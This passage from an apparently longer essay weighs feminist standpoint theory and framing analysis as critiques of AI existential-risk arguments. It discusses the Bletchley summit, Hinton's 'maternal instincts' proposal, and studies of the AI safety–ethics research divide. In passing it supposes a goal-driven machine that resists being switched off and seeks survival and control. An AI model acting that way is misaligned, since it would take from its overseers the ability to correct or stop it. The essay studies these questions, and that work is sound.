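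Kristen Intemann, who defends standpoint theory, concedes part of this. Some feminists had argued that since observations never single out one theory, feminist values may help fill the gap between observation and theory. In *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science* (2005), Intemann examines several versions of that argument and finds that none succeeds. The gap alone does not give anyone's values a role in justifying a theory, so she looks for a different defence.

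Okruhlik's argument survives Haack's criticism because it makes the choice between hypotheses depend on evidence alone. Haack accepts something close to it. She writes that one way to expose a bias is competition between "prejudice and counterprejudice", and in Partisan Review (1995) she again recommends competition between the supporters of rival theories. She warns that diversity should not mean proportional representation, as if all women thought alike, or equal time for cranks. Okruhlik asks for neither. She wants the competition to include rival hypotheses that a uniform group would not have thought of, and Haack gives no reason to object to that.

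Haack's objection to the idea that oppression brings insight is more damaging. If it did, Haack says, the worst-off people, some of whom are men, would have the most insight, rather than the well-educated Western women who usually claim it. Oppressors also control much of the information that reaches the people they oppress, which suggests that oppressed people are at a disadvantage. Toole accepts that marginalised people can absorb false beliefs about their own situation, which is one reason she says they must work to achieve a standpoint. That answer is consistent, but it makes the benefit depend on how well people have done the work, which outsiders may find hard to judge.

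### Srinivasan's search party

Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher then at All Souls College, Oxford, answered Haack and other critics in a talk at King's College London. Srinivasan (2015), in *Does feminist philosophy rest on a mistake?*, begins by observing that philosophers' reasons eventually run out. At Oxford she meets brilliant utilitarians who believe that we ought to stop wild animals from killing one another. She considers this implication a counterexample to utilitarianism, but they accept it. When neither side has any reasons left, she says, only causes such as where people studied or how they grew up can explain the difference.

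G. A. Cohen found this kind of discovery disturbing, but Srinivasan does not think it must destroy knowledge. If we know anything, she argues, we must know some things we believe only because we were born at a certain time and place. The word "feminist" in "feminist philosophy" describes causes of this kind. A philosopher's involvement in feminism leads her to notice certain things and find certain claims compelling, so that involvement belongs to the context of discovery. In the context of justification, Srinivasan says, what matters is whether a claim is true, or at least whether there is good evidence for it, and not whether it is part of feminist orthodoxy or useful to feminists.

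She thinks feminism can still make people better at philosophy by helping them see what others miss. She compares the profession to a search party, which will not be very good at its job if all its members have the same background. This is close to Okruhlik's argument and would apply equally to a conference on AI risk.

But the targets of gendered critiques can also use Srinivasan's defence. Suppose that years of competitive chess have made a man quick to see why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off. He can say that his background led him to the argument and that others should judge it on the evidence. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Feminist Epistemology*, standpoint theorists in general refuse to disparage a belief as "merely caused" when the believer's social location explains it. A critic who relies on them therefore can't dismiss his belief just by tracing it to his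 life as a man. She also has to show that this particular influence leads people into error.

Late in the talk, Srinivasan says she often argues for externalism, the view that a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer is unaware of, as if it were simply the correct theory. But she suspects that the two sides of that debate are using different concepts, and she wants people to adopt the externalist one because she thinks it will serve radical politics. She suggests that many other philosophers secretly argue for their own fame and power, but offers only her suspicion as support.

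This admission is a reason to put less weight on her word that externalism is true, though not on her arguments for it. She also points out that a concept's meaning changes if enough people use it in a new way, so campaigners can sometimes make their description true. That excuse doesn't extend to AI risk, because changing how people use words can't make a superintelligence safe or dangerous.

### Missing evidence and the paradox of bias

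Cassandra Pinnick, another philosopher critical of feminist epistemology, complains that its defenders have not supplied evidence that a feminist standpoint leads to better science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some attempted answers. Kristina Rolin and Wylie argue that researchers who studied the shortage of women in science from a feminist standpoint produced theories that fit the facts better than other researchers' theories. Miriam Solomon suggests that achieving a standpoint involves traits that psychologists associate with creative thinking, which would make the claim testable.

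These answers meet part of Pinnick's demand. But a list of successes does not show how often the approach has failed. Most of the successes also concern gender, where we would expect women's experience to help, so they give little reason to expect an advantage in predicting how machines will behave.

Louise Antony, a philosopher sympathetic to feminism, described what she called the bias paradox. Feminists criticise scientists for bias, then recommend that scientists adopt feminist values, which looks like another bias. If bias is bad, feminists should avoid it too, and if it isn't, their criticism seems to fail. Antony answers that not all biases are bad. The evidence always fits too many explanations, so nobody could begin an inquiry without leaning towards one kind. A doctor who considers common illnesses before rare ones, for example, has a good bias. Antony proposes that we investigate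 which biases lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. Gendered critics have mostly not investigated whether the biases affluent white men bring to the subject of AI are helpful or misleading.

Helen Longino found a related difficulty in standpoint theory. If nobody can judge from a neutral position, it is unclear how anyone could show that one standpoint is better than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rolin's reply that people can compare standpoints without a neutral position if they rely on assumptions that nobody in the discussion has reason to doubt. They can question those assumptions later if a reason turns up. The women in Elliot's example see the same building differently, but they can agree on whether a wheelchair will go up the steps. People in a dispute about superintelligence may share far fewer such assumptions.

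Harding's harshest critics accused her of "a mad form of the genetic fallacy", as though she thought a scientist's gender could settle whether a theory was true. On a calmer reading, she wants to broaden our idea of rationality, not abandon it. The philosophers Quill Kukla and Laura Ruetsche, who have discussed the charge, have both written about how experience trains people's attention. A radiologist sees a tumour where most of us see a smudge, and Ruetsche suggests that some researchers may similarly have learned to recognise social interactions among primates that others overlook. If so, a person's history matters because it gives them access to evidence. Other people can check the radiologist's claim with a biopsy, and they would need a comparable check on anyone else who claims to see what they cannot.

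Intemann goes further than Okruhlik in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that if sustained inquiry has shown sexist or racist values to be unjustified, scientists need not take seriously the theories that rest on them. This would let a critic reject some theories by pointing to the values behind them, but the critic would have to show that the theories depend on those values. The paper-clip story does not depend on admiring mastery, and a reader who detests domination can follow every step of it.

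### Software, surveillance and what people learn from them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete standpoint theory must specify, among other things, whose position gives an advantage, which feature of the position gives it, over whom, and on which subjects. Standpoint theorists usually claim this advantage only on politically contested subjects connected with a group's own subordination. People who make gendered critiques of AI risk arguments seldom state the limits of the advantage.

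For some questions about AI, the claim is plausible. Suppose an employer uses software to track every movement of its warehouse workers, and one worker stops drinking water to avoid trips to the toilet. Her experience is evidence about what the system does to people, and a manager who sees only the numbers may not think to ask about it. Women whose faces appear in pornographic deepfakes are also well placed to say what the harm consists of. Europol's 22-page report mentions women only once, and it might have mentioned them more often if its researchers had begun with those women.

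Automated decisions are a mixed case. A woman rejected by a hiring program knows that she got no explanation and found nobody to appeal to. She doesn't know whether the program rejects equally qualified men less often, because she can't tell from one rejection and the company holds the records. Haack's point about who controls information applies to those records. The woman's experience is a good reason to compare rejection rates for equally qualified men and women, and the comparison shows whether she was right to suspect the program.

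The interview podcast Many Minds (2020) mentions another of Toole's examples, which shows how specific such knowledge can be. Indigenous communities in Australia have long known that certain birds spread fire to flush out prey. Because they live near those birds and have had many chances to watch them, they have a clear advantage over distant scientists on that question. The same experience would give them no special insight into how birds behave on another continent.

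### Whose experience bears on superintelligence?

Nobody has direct experience of a superintelligence. Some people, chiefly the engineers who train and test existing models, have more evidence about those models, and on Toole's definition they have an advantage in predicting what the next models will do. Many of these engineers are affluent men. Standpoint theory gives no reason to ignore their advantage, but it does give a reason to ask which tests they have not thought to run.

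But the argument for existential risk has several parts, and experience of subordination may help people assess some of them. One part is the assumption that companies would keep using a dangerous system. Someone who has spent years reporting safety problems to managers who didn't listen knows something about that, even if she knows no computer science. Another is the question of who would suffer first, and who would have a say, if governments took emergency powers to control AI. People whom governments have watched closely may foresee abuses that those drafting a proposal have missed. This knowledge is about human institutions, and it could count for or against existing proposals.

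One could also argue that the descendants of colonised peoples should perhaps be the first people we ask about superintelligence, because they know more than most about what happens when a society meets one with far more powerful technology. This argument treats machines like conquerors, a mistake Pinker attributed to believers in AI dystopias. A critic who calls the comparison a masculine projection when Musk makes it can't call it an insight when a colonised person makes it, unless she can point to a difference in the reasoning. The comparison is more useful when it doesn't depend on human motives. People who lost their land to a dam know that a powerful agent can ruin lives without wishing anyone harm, as the machine in the paper-clip story does.

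The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò warns against simply deferring to whichever marginalised person is present, which a company or government may be tempted to do if it wants to benefit from such experience. People who get to take part in the discussion have usually had advantages that others in their group lacked, so deferring to them can leave out the people with the worst problems. A professor invited to an AI summit to represent women, for example, may never have had software decide whether she could get a job or a loan. Deference also lets everyone else avoid the work of finding out what is true.

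The classic standpoint theorists did not recommend deference either. Milanovich (2025) says in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* that a critical standpoint is for interpreting marginalised people's beliefs, not for accepting them carelessly. Gendered critics also might not like the results of deference. In the YouGov poll, women and Black respondents seemed no less worried about extinction than men and white respondents. A critic who deferred to them on superintelligence would have to take the danger at least as seriously as the white men do.

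## What does framing analysis reply?

A critic can study what a warning about AI leaves out without making any claim about the person who gave it. Framing analysts, most of whom study communication or public policy, examine speeches, news stories and government agendas to see which problems they include and which they omit. A gendered critic who uses only this method doesn't try to explain anyone's beliefs, so the psychologizing objection doesn't apply.

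### Entman's four functions

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman argued that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. A single text need not cover all four. In his example, American journalists during the Cold War treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

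Entman illustrates the power of a frame with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans, and offered two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who got this version, 72% chose the certain option. Others read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

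Neither version contained a falsehood, so showing that people have framed AI risk in a one-sided way does not by itself show that they are wrong about it.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American politicians and journalists argued before the 1991 Gulf War about whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first. Hardly anyone in that debate proposed negotiations between Iraq and Kuwait, so the public seldom heard of the option. Kielos-Marçal similarly complains that people imagine AI only as a servant or a master.

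Entman finds frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the audience and the culture. Rudra's superhero story is about communicators, and the patriarchal imagination that Kielos-Marçal describes belongs to a culture. Both claims need evidence about what is in people's minds. A critic who writes only about the text can quote it as evidence. But Entman warns that a frame in a text may have no influence on its audience, so a critic who says the frame misleads the public needs evidence about the public.

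### Reading the problem from the remedy

Carol Bacchi (2012), an Australian policy scholar, argues in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. If an employer offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, the implied problem is that women lack training, rather than that managers pass over qualified women.

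Bacchi then asks what assumptions such a proposal rests on, how people came to see the problem this way, what they have left out, and what effects follow. She is not looking for deliberate manipulation. The training scheme rests on the assumption that training would help, whatever the employer's motives. She also tells analysts to ask the same questions about their own proposals, which few gendered critics of AI risk arguments do.

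Her starting point is weaker than it looks, because people choose remedies for many reasons. Inferring a whole worldview from one remedy can be as mistaken as inferring a motive from a lightsaber. For example, a town that buys a fire engine isn't claiming that fires are its only problem or that a shortage of fire engines causes them, and it may have a separate budget for floods.

### Cohn among the defence intellectuals

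In 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher, attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy and then stayed for a year at the university centre that ran it. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) reports that lecturers talked about deep penetration and the need to harden missiles, and that an officer on a submarine invited visitors to "pat the missile".

Other feminists had explained the arms race by "missile envy". Cohn found that explanation too simple and warns against using the lecturers' language to support it. She writes that "individual motivations cannot necessarily be read directly from imagery", because the imagery comes from a wider culture. She asks instead what the language lets people do.

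Much of her answer concerns its reference point. In one argument she quotes, each side has only single-warhead missiles, and destroying one enemy silo takes about two warheads. If both sides have 1,000 missiles and one side fires all of its own, it destroys 500 and has none left, while the other side still has 500. Strategists could therefore conclude that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". That is correct as a count of missiles, but it leaves out the thousand nuclear bombs that have exploded in the victim's country.

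Cohn tried asking informed questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant. When she learned their jargon they talked to her at length, but she could no longer raise her own concerns. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which refers to numbers and types of weapons. She found that she could go for days without thinking about the people the weapons would burn.

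Cohn had arrived as a feminist critic of nuclear weapons, so a masculine ideal can hardly explain why she stopped thinking about the victims. She also liked many of the men and thought them decent. If a vocabulary can have this effect on people with such different motives, a critic can object to it without diagnosing the people who use it.

This is one observer's account of one institution, and she doesn't always follow her own advice. When scientists call a bomb a baby, for instance, she sees signs that men want to take over the power of giving birth. Her account also doesn't refute the strategists' main claim. If leaders are less likely to strike first when doing so would use up more missiles than it destroys, the calculation may help prevent a war, even though it conveys little about the dead.

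### Bletchley Park, twice

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The organisers sorted the risks into misuse and loss of control. As the summit opened, the think tank Chatham House published Amrit Swali's criticism of it, *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*. Swali (2023) argues that "alarmist narratives" distract from harms that women and people of marginalised genders already face.

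Entman's four functions make the two positions easy to compare. The organisers left some of the four unstated, so the moral judgement in their column is inferred from what they chose to discuss.

| | The summit | Swali |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People may use frontier AI to build weapons, or lose control of it | AI already amplifies everyday harms to women and marginalised groups |
| Cause | Malicious users, and advances in capability that nobody predicts | Biased training data and existing inequalities of power |
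| Moral judgement | Threats to everyone's safety deserve the attention of governments first | Abstract risks must not take priority over harm that people are suffering now |
| Remedy | International cooperation, safety research and responsible scaling by developers | A gender perspective in every discussion, feminist principles of data collection and fair treatment of the workers who filter data |

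The two columns overlap more than the headline of Swali's article suggests. She points out that biological weapons can damage fertility and that someone might use AI to design a pathogen that attacks one sex. These are cases of misuse, as are deepfakes and online harassment, and all of them fit the summit's categories. The organisers left them out when they chose their examples. A critic can establish this by reading the programme, which referred to "global inequalities" but, according to Swali, never specifically to gender.

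Her other examples fit the summit less well. She mentions recruitment software that recommended fewer women, a model for predicting liver disease that missed more cases in women, and government systems accused of wrongly withdrawing benefits. Most such systems do one narrow job, unlike frontier AI. She could reply that limiting a safety summit to frontier AI was itself a decision about whose safety counts. That is a reasonable challenge, and the organisers had addressed it beforehand. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. One of the summit's four round tables on risks did cover democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality.

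So the summit resembles the town with the fire engine. Its agenda alone doesn't show that the organisers thought discrimination unimportant. To find out whether the organisers had merely left it to others, a critic would have to check whether those others were dealing with it.

None of this bears on whether AI could help terrorists make a weapon, and Swali doesn't claim that it does. An agenda can leave out important problems, and the problems it includes can still be real. Like Bates, Swali is writing about the gender of the victims, not of the people who give the warnings.

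### A mother for humanity

Hinton's August 2025 proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" is explicitly gendered, whereas critics usually have to argue that a frame is gendered. The problem he identifies is that very capable machines will seek survival and control, and the cause is instrumental convergence. He implies that a good superintelligence would care for us more than for itself, and his remedy is to build one that does, on the model of a mother and her baby.

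Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image dataset helped start the deep learning boom, spoke at the same conference in Las Vegas. She told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly, and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. In her version, the problem is that people might surrender their dignity to a powerful tool. The cause is how people build and use it, and the remedy is to do both more responsibly.

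Bacchi's questions help show what Hinton's and Li's remedies each leave out. Hinton locates the problem in the machine's feelings. He takes for granted that companies will build something that could overpower us, and asks only that it be kind. His analogy also casts humanity as the baby. Good mothers help their babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, but nothing in the analogy explains how people would ever outgrow a superintelligence. Li's remedy keeps adults in charge, but she assumes that they can stay in charge, which Hinton doubts.

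Framing analysis can test what gender adds to a proposal by removing it. Suppose Hinton had asked developers to build machines with a strong and lasting concern for human welfare, without mentioning mothers. Engineers would face the same task and know as little about how to do it, but the proposal would lose the reassurance of a familiar case in which a weaker party, the baby, controls a stronger one. That case depends on evolution, hormones and membership of the same species, none of which applies to a machine. The word "maternal" therefore makes the proposal sound more practicable than it is, and a critic can point this out without any theory about Hinton's relationship with his mother.

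### Who sets the agenda?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group had shaped the field. In their view, it relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined transhumanism, the moral priority of the far future and a form of utilitarianism. Few people hold all these views, yet the approach affected which dangers the field studied and even what it counted as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to continue, but with more varied methods and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. Gender is at most part of their complaint, which resembles Okruhlik's point that a uniform group can test only the hypotheses it has thought of.

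Since then, several researchers have measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics have grown. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable systems under control, while ethics researchers mostly study discrimination, privacy and other current harms to people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled papers and authors by their vocabulary. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

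Safety researchers worked within their own field in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers in 68.2% of theirs. The overall share of same-field collaborations is higher because a collaboration between the two fields counts once in the total but once for each field in the separate percentages. Out of 1,000 collaborations, these percentages imply about 469 between safety researchers, 362 between ethics researchers and 169 between the two fields. If people had chosen partners regardless of field, nearly 500 would have been between the two fields.

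The divide is real, but the numbers may exaggerate it. They work out this way if everybody belongs to one field or the other, but Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as mixed, so their calculation apparently leaves those people out or assigns them to a side. They also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths across it. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody.

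Researchers who never write papers together may still work on the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They found that ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers all came from two conferences, and the safety papers came largely from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers, so the choice of sources may explain some of the contrast.

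They also describe four ways the two fields can deal with each other: confronting, ignoring, politely coexisting and looking for shared problems. They prefer the last. They say confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but goes wrong when critics attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety, or when safety researchers dismiss ethics as non-technical. A framing analyst who moves from analyzing an agenda to judging its authors' characters makes the first mistake.

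The largest of these studies is also the most critical of AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

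Some of this contrast follows from the definitions, as Silva acknowledges. The coding rules assign most research on social bias in language models to ethics. They also don't count catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could fall among the 89% that mention no such harm. The vocabulary is stronger evidence, since the models coded it separately. Safety researchers tended to write about attacks, jailbreaks and outputs, which happen to a model or come out of it, while ethics researchers tended to write about the groups affected. Even among 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Cohn similarly noticed that people who count what happens to missiles can easily stop mentioning the people harmed.

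Extinction is also rare in these papers. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about scheming by AI systems, methods of controlling them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most were about how models work, how to attack them, or how to train them. The growth of safety research is therefore a poor measure of attention to human extinction.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

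Crawford and Rudra, like Swali, call the fear of superintelligence a distraction from harms that AI already causes. This is a causal claim that present harms would have received more concern, money or legislation if people had talked less about extinction. Concern, money and legislation can change independently, so evidence about one doesn't settle the others.

Public concern is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each group read five headlines with short lead texts about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the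 New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

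One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall as big as the earlier one is unlikely.

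The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites this study as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, not after a year of such headlines. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose among them.

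Extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more with harms closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble grasping exponential growth. If so, campaigners have a reason to talk about jobs, but the finding isn't evidence about the probability of extinction, because people can be slow to recognize a real danger.

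Funding research on extinction could affect other AI research in different ways, depending on where the money comes from. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI and moves $3 million of it from research on hiring software to research on extinction. Research on extinction has then crowded out research on hiring software. If the $3 million comes from a donor who would otherwise have bought mosquito nets, people at risk of malaria lose out, and research on hiring software keeps its funding. A donor who first became interested in AI through fear of extinction might even go on to fund both kinds of research.

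The grants made public in 2023 show no sign of a collapse in funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation promised $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the foundation promised the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows what these groups would have received without those headlines.

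Law is even harder to judge. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that executives have long dominated policy in many industries, usually by playing down risks.

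Swoboda and colleagues draw their legislative evidence mainly from the United States. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the complaint is "largely unsupported", though they grant that some trade-offs are possible. Work to remove bias from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent extinction.

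One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk. That is a reason to look for evidence they did not include, some of which has appeared since. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The next month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Silva notes that the safety frameworks AI companies publish mostly oblige them to act on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most do not require similar action on discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. Here the agenda has consequences, because it determines which harms can stop a release.

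These exclusions fit the complaint, but they don't show that talk of extinction caused them. The British announcement stressed crime and national security, and a government hostile to regulation might have dropped bias from its plans even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. A company may also handle discrimination under another policy. Nobody seems to have tested the complaint properly, which would require comparing what similar governments or companies did about present harms after hearing different amounts about extinction.

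Critics who make the complaint have frames of their own. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and seriously discuss "actual risks". The word "actual" implies that extinction isn't a real risk. On Bacchi's method, proposing to change the subject implies that the problem is too much talk, and leaves out the possibility that some dangers need work years before they arrive. A reader who thinks some dangers do need such early work will find the editorial as one-sided as Swali found the summit.

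### From an agenda to gender

The studies of safety and ethics research classify papers by subject, vocabulary and collaborators. They report no results about the researchers' gender, so they can't show that men made the safety agenda what it is. Silva's findings are about race. Horváthová's five newspaper articles quoted only men, but not all of them took the apocalypse seriously.

A simple count wouldn't be enough either. Suppose women wrote a larger share of ethics papers than of safety papers. They might have brought different concerns to the field, or they might have gone where colleagues made them welcome and then taken up the concerns they found there.

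Random assignment can separate these explanations, as an example from India shows. In the 1990s India began to reserve a third of village council leaderships for women, and some states chose the villages roughly at random. The economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo reported in 2004 that councils led by women invested more in what village women had asked for, such as drinking water. The leader's sex changed the councils' priorities, and this finding did not depend on any theory of what male leaders secretly wanted.

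An AI summit organiser could try something similar by randomly selecting several planning panels, some mostly female and some mostly male, and asking each to list the risks it would discuss. The mostly female panels might list deepfakes when the mostly male ones don't, though both might still list loss of control.
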